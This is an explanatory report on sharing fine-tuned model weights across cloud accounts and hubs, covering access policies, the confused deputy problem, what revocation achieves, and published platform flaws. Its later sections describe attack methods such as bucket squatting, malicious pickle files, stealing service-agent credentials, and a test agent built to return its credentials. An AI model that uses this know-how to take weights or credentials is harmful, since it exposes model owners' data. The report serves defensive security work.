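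The two methods also behave differently if someone deletes ImportRole and creates a new role with the same name. When a policy names a role as its principal, AWS ties the permission to that role's hidden ID, so the new role has no access until the owner edits the policy. A condition on the role's name still works for the new role. Naming the role as principal is safer, but a routine rebuild of the hosting account can then break the import without warning.

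Even a policy that names one exact role can't control who uses that role. For failed imports, the guide tells the administrator to add their own identity to the list of those who may assume the import role, assume it, and copy a configuration file out of the research account's bucket. The same command with a different file name would copy the weights. This is a sensible way to find a permission error, but it shows that the hosting account's administrators can copy the files whenever they want. The research team should decide whether to share on that basis, even if the hosting team only intends to run the model on Bedrock. The hosting team should remove the administrator from that list once the import works.

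### The confused deputy problem

ImportRole has to trust Bedrock, which serves many customers, so there is a risk that another customer could get Bedrock to use the role on their behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more permissions than its user does something for them that they could not have done alone.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy traces the problem to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics, and when one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. According to Hardy, the compiler had permissions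 from two sources, its own directory and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which it was using for each file.

The same thing could happen with a carelessly configured import role. Suppose ImportRole trusts Bedrock without any conditions, and a customer with no connection to either team starts an import job in account 999900001111. The customer enters ImportRole's ARN, which is not a secret, as the job's role and the research team's bucket as the source. Because Bedrock can assume ImportRole and ImportRole can read the bucket, Bedrock would fetch the weights and set up the model in the customer's account if nothing else stopped the request.

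The hosting team prevents this in the role's trust policy, the resource policy that determines who may assume a role:

```
"Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
"Principal": {"Service": "bedrock.amazonaws.com"},
"Condition": {
  "ArnLike": {"aws:SourceArn":
    "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:777788889999:model-import-job/*"},
  "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceAccount": "777788889999"}
}
```

According to AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, an AWS service's requests identify the account and resource it is acting for. `aws:SourceAccount` checks the account. The stranger's job comes from 999900001111, but the policy requires 777788889999, so AWS refuses to let Bedrock assume the role. `aws:SourceArn` checks the resource, and this policy accepts only import jobs that the hosting account runs in us-east-1. Without this second check, any kind of Bedrock job in the hosting account could use the role.

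AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* calls `aws:SourceArn` with a full ARN the most effective protection. Some ARNs, such as those of S3 buckets, don't include an account number, so a policy that relies on one also needs `aws:SourceAccount`. When a policy has both conditions, both must hold for the request to succeed. The sample in AWS's *Create a service role for importing pre-trained models* has a different account number in each condition, so an administrator who copies it and corrects only one creates a role that Bedrock can never assume.

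AWS treats these conditions as optional for import roles and says that some of its services make further checks against this kind of misuse, so leaving out the conditions may not expose the model. But an administrator can't easily find out which checks apply to a particular request, and adding the conditions takes a minute. The conditions restrict only Bedrock's use of the role, so they don't stop a hosting administrator from assuming the role directly to copy files.

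An outside company can also be the confused deputy. Suppose a hosting company runs models for many clients, and each client creates a role that lets the company read that client's bucket. One client could give the company the ARN of another client's role, and the company's software would then fetch the other client's model. `aws:SourceAccount` doesn't help, because it applies only to requests from AWS's own services.

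AWS's solution is an external ID. The hosting company gives each client a different ID, say 12345 for the first and 67890 for the second, and sends that client's ID whenever it assumes a role on the client's behalf. The first client's trust policy requires 12345. If the second client submits the first client's role, the company sends 67890 and AWS rejects the request. The company has to generate the IDs itself, because a client that chose its own could enter someone else's.

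### Registry entries and the files behind them

A company with dozens of models can use SageMaker's Model Registry to find them instead of searching through buckets. Each entry in this catalogue describes one version of a model, and related versions form a model group. AWS's *Register a Model Version* shows that an entry contains the address of the model's weights in an S3 bucket and the address of its container image in Amazon ECR, AWS's storage service for such images. The files stay where they are, under their own policies.

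Since 28 June 2024, owners have been able to share model groups through Resource Access Manager. AWS's announcement, *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports cross-account machine learning (ML) model sharing* (2024), said that authorised users could "instantly discover and use" shared models in their own accounts. The owner creates a share, the recipient accepts an invitation, and the model group appears in the recipient's list. The owner can choose whether to allow accounts outside its organisation (AWS, *Set up discoverability*, 2026), so separate companies can share models this way, which Bedrock's sharing feature does not allow.

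Using a shared model requires more permissions than seeing it. AWS's *Cross-account discoverability* distinguishes between discoverability, the ability to see a shared model group, and accessibility, the ability to register or deploy models from it. The sample policy for discoverability lets the recipient list the versions in a group and read their descriptions. A recipient with only these permissions can find the address of the weights but cannot download them from the bucket.

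To deploy the model, the recipient needs permissions from as many as four separate policies:

| What the recipient has to do | Where the owner allows it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| See the model group and its versions | Model group's policy, usually through Resource Access Manager | `sagemaker:DescribeModelPackageGroup`, `sagemaker:DescribeModelPackage`, `sagemaker:ListModelPackages` |
| Create a model in its own account from an entry | Model group's policy | `sagemaker:CreateModel` |
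| Read the weights | S3 bucket's policy | `s3:GetObject` |
| Download the container image | ECR repository's policy | `ecr:BatchGetImage`, `ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer` |
| Decrypt the weights | Key's policy, or a grant on the key | `kms:Decrypt` |

The recipient's own roles need matching permissions, and a missing permission usually shows up as a failed deployment. In its troubleshooting advice, AWS describes a user who can't create a model from another account's entry because no resource policy allows `sagemaker:CreateModel`.

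The owner has to choose an encryption key before training. If the training job's output has no chosen key, SageMaker uses a default S3 key, which AWS warns cannot be shared with another account. The owner then has to save the weights again with a customer managed key before the recipient can read them.

AWS's sample code for cross-account deployment, in *Deploy a Model from the Registry with Python*, grants far more access than the recipient needs. The bucket policy allows the whole recipient account to take any S3 action (`s3:*`) on every file in the bucket, and the image policy allows it any ECR action (`ecr:*`). The recipient could delete or replace the weights, or upload a container image with its own code, which the owner's systems would run if they later loaded that image.

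The sample also includes `sagemaker:UpdateModelPackage`, which lets the recipient change a registry entry, including its approval status. Some SageMaker project templates automatically deploy approved versions to production. If one is in use, a recipient could release a version that the owner was still reviewing.

In a blog post about a similar set-up, however, AWS says the deployment account needs only read access to the bucket. The samples in *Register a Model Version* grant only read access to the bucket and the image repository, although they too grant it to the whole account. These samples are the better starting point, but an owner should replace the account with a single role and limit the bucket policy to the folder that holds the shared model.

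The registry entry and the files may also belong to different accounts. AWS describes an arrangement in which a training account keeps the weights and images but registers its models in a central account's registry. The central account can share the entry with a third account, but it can't grant access to the training account's bucket. A team therefore needs permission from both accounts to deploy the model.

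Because of this separation, a recipient given access only to the registry can browse the catalogue but can't get any weights. If the bucket policy is too loose, however, a recipient with permission to read the bucket can download the files directly, and the download won't appear in the registry. To find out who can copy a model, an owner has to check the policies on the bucket and the key, because the list of registry shares doesn't include this information.

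### Private repositories on a model hub

Some organisations share models through a hub outside their cloud provider, such as the Hugging Face Hub. A hub stores each model in a repository, a folder that records every change to its files. The owner can make a repository public or keep it private. Anyone who can read a private repository can download the weights to a machine in any cloud account, or to a laptop. The hub has its own permissions, which the policies and keys in the owner's cloud account don't affect.

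Teams usually keep their private models in a Hugging Face organisation, which is a group of users with shared repositories. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles for members:

- **Read** lets a member see and download the organisation's repositories.
- **Contributor** adds the right to create repositories and change only those.
- **Write** adds the right to change all of them.
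- **Admin** adds control of the organisation itself.

A partner who only has to download a model needs the read role. However, that role applies across the organisation's repositories, so a partner's engineer who joins to download one model may be able to download the others too.

Resource groups can narrow this down. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, an administrator can put related repositories into a group, and members must join the group to reach them. Each member has a separate role in each group, and a repository can belong to only one group. An owner could put the model it shares with the partner in one group and everything else in other groups, then add the partner's engineer only to the first. The one-group limit is awkward when two partners need some of the same models, because the owner can't put the same repository in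 a group for each partner.

Software logs in with an access token that belongs to a particular user. Hugging Face offers read, write and fine-grained tokens. A read token works for every repository its user can read, including private ones that belong to the user's organisations. Suppose an engineer belongs to three organisations and puts a read token on a partner's server so that the server can download one model. Anyone who can read the token there can download the private models of all three organisations, and people often leak tokens by accident.

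A fine-grained token can cover a single model, which makes it the right choice for a partner's server. Fine-grained tokens aren't always that narrow, though. In July 2026, Hugging Face introduced ready-made sets of permissions for them, including one called Full Access (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). The user should check the preset's permission summary before creating the token.

Administrators of organisations on Hugging Face's Team and Enterprise plans can see which tokens have access to the organisation and what permissions they carry, so they can look for tokens that are too broad or no longer used. An organisation accepts all types of token by default, but its administrators can choose to accept only fine-grained tokens or to require administrator approval for them. Approval is the stronger setting for an organisation that shares private models with outsiders, because an administrator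 can reject a fine-grained token that covers more than the one model the partner needs.

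## What can the recipient do with a shared model, and what can the owner take back?

A recipient that has downloaded a model from a bucket or a hub can do anything with the files that the owner can. Query access and managed copies allow less, but a managed copy may spread further than the owner expects. In the table below, "probably" marks an inference from how the service works, and "unconfirmed" marks a point that isn't clear from the provider's sharing instructions.

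| Can the recipient... | Query access | Managed copy | File access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model? | Only by sending queries to the owner's running model | Yes, in its own account | Yes, on any suitable machine |
| Copy it again? | No | Bedrock: yes, to other Regions. Azure and Google Cloud: probably | Yes |
| Pass it on? | Not the model, only its answers | Bedrock: unconfirmed, and only within the organisation. Azure and Google Cloud: probably | Yes, to anyone |
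| Fine-tune it further? | No | Azure: yes. Bedrock and Google Cloud: unconfirmed | Yes |
| Download the weights? | No | Bedrock and Azure: the sharing process includes no download. Google Cloud: possibly | Yes |
| Who in the recipient account inherits these powers? | The identities the owner named, or anyone the administrators choose if the owner named the whole account | Probably anyone the administrators choose | Anyone who can read a place where the files are stored |

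### Copying and passing on a managed copy

On Bedrock, a recipient can copy a shared model to other Regions. AWS suggests that production teams do this to shorten response times and to have a spare if one Region fails. Each copy is a separate model, so a recipient that later agrees to delete the model has to delete the copy in each Region.

AWS doesn't explain whether the recipient can share its copy with a third account. The recipient's administrators can give a role in their own account the permissions needed for sharing, but Bedrock might not let that role share a copy of someone else's model. If it did, the copy could go only to another account in the same organisation.

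On Azure, the recipient can probably pass the model on by training it a little more, which produces a new checkpoint that the recipient can copy to other subscriptions in the tenant. According to Microsoft, a fine-tuning job needs at least 10 examples, but so few have no noticeable effect on the model's answers. A recipient could therefore run a very small job and get nearly the same model under a new name. The copy feature doesn't allow copying to another company's tenant, but the recipient could try to deploy the new model there directly.

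Recipients have the most freedom on Google Cloud. They control the project that holds the copy, so they can probably give a third project, even one that belongs to another company, the same export permission that the owner gave them.

A recipient with query access can't pass on the model itself, but it can build a service that forwards other people's questions to the model. The owner then sees requests from the recipient's software and can't tell who wrote them.

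### Who inherits access

According to AWS, a recipient account's own policies apply to anything it receives through AWS Resource Access Manager, so if an owner shares a model with the whole account, that account's administrators decide who may copy it. AWS lists custom models among the resources that customers can share with a single role or user, so an owner can be more selective than the Bedrock website suggests. The owner can also write its own permission for the share to limit what the recipient may do with the model and under what conditions.

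These limits apply to the original. Once there is a copy, the recipient's administrators probably decide who can use it, because they control their own staff's permissions and can choose the copy's encryption key. Sharing with one trusted role therefore limits who can make the copy, but not who can use it afterwards.

### Revoking a Bedrock share

To revoke a share on the Bedrock website, the owner selects it, types "revoke" and confirms. This deletes the share and removes every account in it (AWS, *Revoke access to a shared model*). To remove only one account, the owner sends Resource Access Manager a `DisassociateResourceShare` request that names the share and the account. One share can cover several accounts and several models (AWS, *Update access to a shared model*), so revoking it on the website may cut off more access than the owner intended. Creating a separate share for each recipient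 and model avoids this.

An administrator can also turn off resource sharing for the whole organisation. AWS warns that accounts in the organisation then lose access to everything they received through this sharing. That can include networks and databases, so turning off sharing is a poor way to withdraw one model.

If the recipient hasn't copied the model yet, revoking the share ends its access, because Bedrock requires a copy before the recipient can send any queries. If the recipient has already made a copy, it's unclear whether revoking the share also ends access to that copy. AWS says that recipients lose access to "the shared resources" when the owner deletes a share, but it doesn't specify whether these include existing copies, even in its instructions for revoking, copying and encrypting Bedrock models.

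The recipient's copy probably keeps working after the owner revokes the share. The share refers to the original model, and the copy job creates a new model with its own name and encryption settings, so running the copy shouldn't depend on the owner's key. AWS also promotes copying for production systems and disaster recovery, where the recipient needs a model that keeps working despite changes in a development account.

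There is weak evidence, however, that AWS blocks the recipient's copy after revocation. According to AWS's *View information about shared models*, the copy appears in the recipient's list with the status "Shared", so Bedrock may keep a record of where it came from. AWS could use that record to block the copy.

AWS has a similar feature for Rekognition Custom Labels, its service for training image-recognition models. *Copying an Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels model (SDK)* describes a policy that lets another account copy a model. The owner can later delete the policy. Because the policy controls permission to copy, deleting it should prevent new copies but not affect existing ones, though AWS doesn't confirm this for Rekognition either.

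To test whether a copy still works after the share is revoked, the owner could share a model trained on harmless data, wait for the recipient to copy it, revoke the share, and ask the recipient to query the copy. Without such a test, the owner should assume that the copy will keep working, and the recipient shouldn't build a product that depends on it.

### What disabling the owner's key achieves

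An owner who encrypted the original with a customer managed key can delete the key policy statement that lets the recipient's role decrypt it. This blocks new copies even if someone forgets to revoke the share, and the owner can still use the model.

The owner can also block Bedrock's access to a custom model. According to AWS, revoking Bedrock's grant on the model's key or removing Bedrock's access in the key's policy does this. Disabling the key should have the same effect. All of these measures also stop the owner from using the model.

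Disabling the original model's key doesn't affect a copy encrypted with a different key. If the recipient chose a key in its own account, the owner can't disable it, because AWS's *disable_key* doesn't work on keys in another account. If the recipient didn't choose a key, AWS encrypts the copy with one of its own keys, which customers can't disable.

The owner might keep more control if the recipient encrypted the copy with a key from the owner's account. AWS tells customers to select a key that they "have access to", which could include the owner's key if its policy gave the copying role enough permissions. Disabling that key should also block the copy. This is an inference, since AWS doesn't describe this arrangement, and the owner and recipient would have to test it. It also wouldn't stop a dishonest recipient from making another copy under a different key before the owner disabled the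 first one.

Disabling a key can also take time to cut off access. AWS services usually encrypt data with a data key and use the customer's key only to unlock that data key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running virtual machine. The machine's hardware already holds the unlocked data key, so it can still read and write to the disk after the customer's key becomes unusable. If someone detaches the disk and tries to reattach it, the attempt fails.

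A Bedrock model that is already running might continue in the same way. But Bedrock checks whether a role may decrypt with the model's key, so changing the key's policy could stop queries sooner than revoking the share. AWS doesn't say how long either would take, so an owner in a hurry should do both.

The owner should disable the key rather than delete it. A disabled key is easy to re-enable, but deletion is permanent, and the owner would lose everything that only that key can decrypt.

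### Downloaded files and deleted originals

Removing a bucket permission stops future downloads but doesn't affect files the recipient already has. A model that a hosting team has imported into Bedrock, as in HKU SPACE AI Hub's guide, should also keep working, because the import creates a separate copy in the hosting account. The recipient's software would fail at its next restart only if it fetches the weights from the owner's bucket each time it starts and the recipient hasn't saved the files elsewhere.

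Microsoft is clearer than AWS about what happens to copies. On Azure, a copy remains after the original is deleted, as Muralidharan confirms. Microsoft tells customers who want to delete the model in both places to "deploy the model separately in each region", but presumably means "delete". The recipient may find this difficult because Microsoft's deletion instructions use the Foundry portal, where copied models don't appear. A recipient that has promised to delete its copy may therefore need Microsoft's help.

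With direct deployment on Azure, the recipient has no stored copy, so the owner has more control. If the owner removes the deploying identity's access to the original model, that identity should be unable to create new deployments. Microsoft doesn't explain what happens to deployments already running.

The owner may not be able to delete the original at that point, because Microsoft doesn't let customers delete a fine-tuned model that still has a deployment. If this rule covers deployments in other subscriptions, a recipient could block the deletion by keeping its deployment. To prevent this, the owner could insist on permission to delete deployments in the recipient's subscription, although the recipient could later revoke it.

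If the owner deletes the original model, the recipient's copy most likely survives because it is a separate model in the recipient's project, though Google Cloud's copying guide doesn't discuss this case. The owner can prevent further copies by removing the recipient's export permission. If the original is running on an endpoint, the owner has to remove it from there before deleting it, as Google Cloud's *Delete a model from Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry* explains. Anyone who was querying it there loses access when it is removed.

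### What only a contract can take back

Query access is the easiest grant to reverse. The owner removes the permission or shuts the model down, and the recipient keeps only the answers it has already collected. If the recipient was using a role in the owner's AWS account, the owner should remove the role's permissions as well as the recipient's right to assume it. Otherwise the recipient can keep querying the model until its temporary credentials expire.

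The owner can also fully reverse a Bedrock share before the recipient copies the model. On all three clouds, the owner can withdraw permission to copy or download a model, but this only prevents further copies. The owner can't recall downloaded files or an Azure copy by changing its own settings, and probably can't recall a Bedrock or Google Cloud copy that way either.

Inside one company, the owner may not need the recipient's cooperation to get a shared model deleted. Bedrock models can be shared only within one organisation, and Azure models can be copied only within one tenant, so a central administrator with sufficient rights in the recipient account can delete a managed copy and check that it is gone. Between separate companies, the owner usually has to rely on a contract that requires the recipient to delete the model when the agreement ends.

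The contract should cover copies in every Region, downloaded files and backups. It should also cover any model the recipient has fine-tuned from the owner's, since that model will still contain much of what the owner's training added. A deadline and a written confirmation make it easier to hold the recipient to its promise, but the owner usually can't search the recipient's accounts and laptops to check that the confirmation is true.

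## How have flaws in cloud platforms exposed fine-tuned models?

A contract with the recipient doesn't protect a model from an outsider who gets it through a flaw in the cloud provider's systems. Since 2024, security researchers have published a series of such flaws in the services that train, store and run models. They mostly tested the flaws in their own accounts and reported them to the provider before publishing.

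The flaws came from ordinary mistakes. Providers gave their own services more permissions than they needed, stored files under names a stranger could guess, loaded model files that can contain programs, and ran different customers' models on the same machines without separating them well enough.

### Service agents and their default permissions

Vertex AI trains and runs models in tenant projects, which Google owns and manages. The machines there need files from the customer's project, so Google gives them a service agent that can fetch those files. Google creates these agents automatically and sets their permissions, and the customer's administrators may never have reviewed them.

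This becomes a problem when the machine also runs customer-supplied code. A program on a cloud machine can ask the metadata service, at an internal address, for temporary credentials for the machine's identity. If that identity is a service agent, the program gets all of the agent's permissions, which may go far beyond those of the person who started it (privilege escalation).

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Vertex AI. In a test project, the researchers ran a custom job, which is a training job that runs the customer's own code. Starting one required only the permission `aiplatform.customJobs.create`. The job ran as a service agent that could create, read, change and delete every storage bucket in the project. It could also read every table in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large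 datasets. Someone authorised only to train models could therefore have taken any weights or training data stored in the project. Google has since fixed the flaw, as the trade publication SC Media also reported.

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published by the same team in March 2026, reports a similar finding about Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents (programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks). The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them in its answer. The credentials belonged to a service agent whose default permissions let it list and read the files in every storage bucket in the customer's project.

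Unit 42's researchers didn't take a fine-tuned model in this test, but they could have accessed any weights in the project's buckets. A company could have exposed its weights by deploying an unrelated agent in the same project, such as one that answers questions about holiday leave. The researchers deployed the malicious agent themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to trick someone into deploying one, perhaps by publishing it as a ready-made assistant, or take control of an agent already running.

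Google changed the process for deploying agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. It also revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. Google recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account. Customers can limit that account to the one bucket the agent needs, so that it can't reach weights in other buckets. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions, so customers who keep the default should check what it allows.

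Google doesn't always regard this kind of access as a flaw. In January 2026, the security company XM Cyber described two ways for users with few permissions to take over Vertex AI service agents, and Google replied that the services were "working as intended". XM Cyber calls these confused deputy attacks, after the problem that Hardy described. Google's position makes some sense if customers know that permission to start a job can amount to permission to read the project's files. Owners should therefore grant permission to start jobs as carefully as they grant permission to read files.

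AWS had a comparable problem with the roles it creates for its services. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) found that SageMaker's quick set-up created a role that could read and write files in every S3 bucket in the account. The researchers loaded a malicious model from Hugging Face into SageMaker. SageMaker automatically ran a script that came with the model, and the script used the role to plant code in buckets belonging to another AWS service. A setting in Hugging Face's software that blocks code from downloaded models did not stop the script, because SageMaker's own software ran it.

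AWS responded by limiting the default role to buckets created during set-up. It also emailed affected customers, telling them to narrow their existing roles. If nobody acted on the email, an account from before the change may still have a role that can read all its weights.

### One deployed model could read the others

*ModeLeak* describes a second flaw, which didn't depend on training jobs. The researchers altered a harmless model's container image so that they could control the machine it ran on, then deployed the model in their test project. The machine used a Google-managed account for serving models. This account had read-only access, which was enough to copy the container images and files of every model deployed from the project.

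These included adapters for fine-tuned language models. The Google Cloud console greyed out the export button for such models, so an owner could reasonably have thought that nobody could take the weights. The researchers found the adapter files in a storage bucket in the tenant project and copied them. They confirmed where the files had come from by matching the number in a bucket's path to a model in their own registry.

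Disabling export only stopped customers from requesting a copy through the Model Registry. Vertex AI still had to load the adapter to answer queries, so Google had to store the files in a bucket that the serving account could read. When a program requests a file from a bucket, Google Cloud checks whether the program's identity may read it, regardless of the export setting. The malicious model ran under the serving account, so its requests for the files succeeded.

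The account had access to all the models' files but needed only one model's. If each deployment had used its own identity, the malicious model could have read only its own files.

An outsider could have exploited this flaw by publishing a malicious model on a public hub and waiting for somebody to deploy it. Anyone with permission to deploy models in a project could have exposed a colleague's valuable fine-tuned model in the same project by deploying the malicious one. Unit 42 recommends giving very few people this permission and testing new models in an environment separate from production.

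### Bucket names that a stranger could guess

No two buckets on Google Cloud can have the same name, and neither can two S3 buckets on AWS. If a program chooses bucket names by a fixed formula, a stranger who knows the formula can create the bucket first and wait for the program to use it. Security researchers call this bucket squatting.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), published by Unit 42 on 16 June 2026, describes a flaw that could have exposed models on their way to Vertex AI. When a developer uploads a model with Google's Python library, the library first puts the files in a staging bucket, a temporary store from which Vertex AI collects them. If the developer didn't choose a bucket, the library generated a name from the project's ID and the region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. If a stranger had already created the bucket, the library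 uploaded the model into the stranger's project.

The attack worked under these conditions:

- The developer had not named a staging bucket.
- The default bucket did not exist yet in that region, for example because the project had never used Vertex AI there.
- The attacker had a Google Cloud project of their own and knew the victim's project ID, which is often public.

The attacker needed no access to the victim's project. The attacker owned the bucket and could read the model files as soon as the upload finished, whether or not the victim ever deployed the model. The victim's bucket policies didn't help, since they don't apply to a bucket in someone else's project.

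Running code on the victim's machines was harder and depended on timing. The attacker had to replace the uploaded file with a malicious one before Vertex AI's service agent read it. In Hadad's tests, that left about 2.5 seconds. A person could hardly react that fast, so Hadad used a program that started automatically whenever a file arrived. In one test, it detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the file by 1.4 seconds, about a second before the service agent read it. The victim then had to deploy the model. When the serving machine loaded the replacement, the hidden code ran and sent the machine's credentials to the attacker.

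These credentials belonged to a serving account with the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*. The account could read files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. It could also list the names of the BigQuery datasets and tables in the victim's project. An attacker who missed the 2.5-second window did not get this access but still had the model the victim had uploaded.

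Hadad's result also raises doubts about how far Google's earlier fix went. In 2024, Unit 42 wrote that Google had eliminated the specific problems reported in *ModeLeak*, yet the serving account could still read other deployments' files in 2026. Google may have blocked the researchers' 2024 route without narrowing the account's permissions, but neither study describes the change in enough detail to tell. Until Google clarifies this, owners can't safely assume that models deployed from one project are isolated from each other.

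Hadad reported the upload flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google fixed it in two steps. Version 1.144.0 of the library, released on 31 March, added a random value to the bucket name so that nobody could guess it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belonged to the customer. Hadad lists versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 as affected; 1.140.0 was the latest at the time of testing. Releases between 1.140.0 and 1.144.0 had neither fix, so they were probably vulnerable too.

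The library runs on customers' own computers, so customers have to upgrade it themselves. Hadad recommends version 1.148.0 or later and says developers should also name their own staging bucket.

Google had already dealt with the same mistake in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing training runs. According to *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, guessable bucket names let an attacker steal another customer's models, tamper with them or run code. The flaw affected versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. If these are versions of the same Python library, as seems likely from the numbers, Google corrected the mistake in one function while a later release still had it in another.

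AWS made this mistake earlier. In 2024, Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* described it in six AWS services, including SageMaker Canvas, a no-code tool for building models. Canvas stored its files in a bucket named after the Region and the customer's account ID. An attacker who created that bucket first would have received the training data users imported and could have changed it before training. AWS fixed the SageMaker flaw by 25 March 2024 and told SC Media that customers didn't need to do anything.

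Aqua Security's tests also showed that the `aws:ResourceAccount` condition, which HKU SPACE AI Hub's guide uses in its import role, can stop this kind of attack. AWS had included the condition in the role it created for another of the six services. When the researchers claimed that service's bucket name first, the setup failed with an error and no files went to the wrong account. However, the attack worked if the user responded to the error by switching to a role without the condition.

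The mistake has recurred repeatedly. In September 2026, AWS (2026) disclosed that a plugin for its code-security service lacked an ownership check and could have sent a customer's private source code to a stranger's bucket.

### Model files that can run code

Hadad's replacement file could run code because it was in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which many machine-learning tools use for models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Those instructions can call any function, so opening the file can run an attacker's code before the program has checked what it loaded.

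Safetensors, the format that Bedrock's import feature requires, is safer than pickle because it stores only the weights and a description of their layout. Hugging Face recommends it and advises against pickle files in production.

Even a safer format like Safetensors wouldn't have kept Hadad's uploaded model secret, since the attacker could read any file in the bucket. Safetensors also doesn't protect against malicious code in other parts of a model package. In *ModeLeak* the code was in the container image, and in Aqua Security's test it was in a script supplied with the model. Anyone who deploys a model from an unknown source has to check these parts as well as the weights.

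Another defence is to sign the file so the software loading it can detect changes. SageMaker's Python library did this with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. Anyone who obtains that key can sign a malicious file, and the check will accept it.

AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) describes two flaws in how an AWS library checked models' signatures. The library stored the signing key in the settings of the model's container, which anyone with permission to look up the model's description could see. A person who could also write to the model's bucket could replace the model with a malicious file that had a valid signature. One of the library's loading programs skipped the signature check entirely, so write access to the bucket was enough. AWS fixed both flaws in versions 2.257.2 and 3.8.0, but customers also have to rebuild models made with older versions,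 which may still contain the key.

This flaw could have let the recipient of a shared registry entry attack its owner. A recipient that can view an entry has the `sagemaker:DescribeModelPackage` permission, one of the permissions that revealed the key. AWS's sample code for cross-account deployment also lets the recipient write to the owner's bucket. An owner that followed the sample and registered a model built with an affected version could have given the recipient everything needed to run code in the owner's containers.

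AWS had to fix the same weakness in other parts of the library in 2026. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists one case in training jobs that run remotely. AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) describes another, in which anyone in the account who could look up a pipeline (a series of automated steps) could read the key. In version 3.11.0, AWS replaced the single key with a pair. The private key, which creates signatures, stays on the user's computer. AWS stores only the public key, which can only check them, so an attacker who reads the stored key can no longer forge signatures.

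### Machines shared between customers

Some providers run many customers' models in one cluster, a group of machines that work as a single system. Each model runs in its own container, which is supposed to isolate it from the others. In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz broke this isolation on three platforms. The providers have since fixed the flaws.

Researchers at Wiz uploaded a copy of GPT-2 containing malicious code to Hugging Face as a pickle file. Hugging Face scanned such files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them because many of its users relied on the format. The code obtained the credentials of the machine it ran on, which the researchers used to get secrets stored in the cluster. They concluded that an attacker could have used this access to reach other customers' private models. A separate flaw in Hugging Face's application-hosting service also let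 them read and overwrite other customers' container images.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that Replicate, a company that runs customers' models, kept requests from many customers in one queue. The researchers' malicious container shared a network connection with software already logged in to this queue, so they could insert their own commands. They tested this on a request from a second account they owned, and were able to read the question and answer and change the answer. An attacker could have used this flaw to query other customers' private models without copying any weights. Replicate's staff write in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) that they deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours of speaking to Wiz.

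The damage could have been greatest on SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models from the business-software company SAP. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers with an ordinary customer's permissions got around the limits on their container's network access. They then found file stores with no password, which held customers' code and training data in a folder for each customer. They also found a management program that let them take control of the whole cluster. With that control, they could have read other customers' models and those customers' stored credentials for AWS and other clouds. A thief could have used the credentials to take models that the customers had never put on SAP's service.

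SAP first tried to fix these flaws on 16 February 2024, but Wiz got around the patch within two weeks, and SAP didn't fully fix them until 15 May.

A flaw in shared software can also affect several providers at once. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), also from Wiz, presented one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use NVIDIA's graphics processors. The toolkit checked that files were safe before connecting them to a container, but an attacker could change where a file path led after the check. A malicious container could then reach all the files on its host machine.

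The researchers tried this on two platforms. At Replicate, they found the password to the shared queue, which gave them another route to other customers' requests. At DigitalOcean, they obtained credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit. Ben-Sasson and Riancho conclude that providers should add a stronger barrier between customers, such as virtual machines, rather than rely on containers alone.

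Azure comes up in these cases only because customers had stored credentials for it, and for other clouds, with SAP. None of these researchers were testing Azure's fine-tuning service, so this is not evidence that it is safer.

### Which flaws crossed between customers

Owners can decide who works and what runs in their own project or account, so they have much more control over a flaw confined to it than over one that lets in another customer of the same provider. The table sorts the cases on this basis.

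| Flaw | Could another customer get in? | What was within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI training jobs (2024) | No, only someone who could run a job in the project | All of the project's storage buckets and BigQuery tables |
| Vertex AI deployed models (2024) | No, unless someone in the project deployed the attacker's model | Every model deployed from the project, including adapters |
| Vertex AI Agent Engine (2026) | No, unless someone in the project deployed the attacker's agent | All files in the project's storage buckets |
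| Vertex AI uploads (2026) | Yes | The uploaded model, and other deployed models if the attacker also got code to run |
| Vertex AI Experiments (2026) | Yes | Models |
| SageMaker default role (2025) | No, unless someone in the account loaded the attacker's model | All of the account's S3 buckets |
| SageMaker signing keys (2026) | Only with permission to look up the key and write to the bucket | The ability to run code where the model or pipeline runs |
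| SageMaker Canvas (2024) | Yes | Training data |
| Hugging Face (2024) | Yes | Secrets that could have opened private models |
| Replicate (2024) | Yes | Questions, answers and the use of private models |
| SAP AI Core (2024) | Yes | Models, training data and cloud credentials |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit at DigitalOcean (2025) | Yes | Models, source code and secrets |

When a model is shared across accounts, a flaw confined to the recipient's account may still expose the owner's files. For example, SageMaker's old default role had permission to read every S3 bucket, including those in other accounts. If an owner's bucket policy granted access to the recipient's whole account, a malicious model running under that role in the recipient's account could have read the owner's weights.

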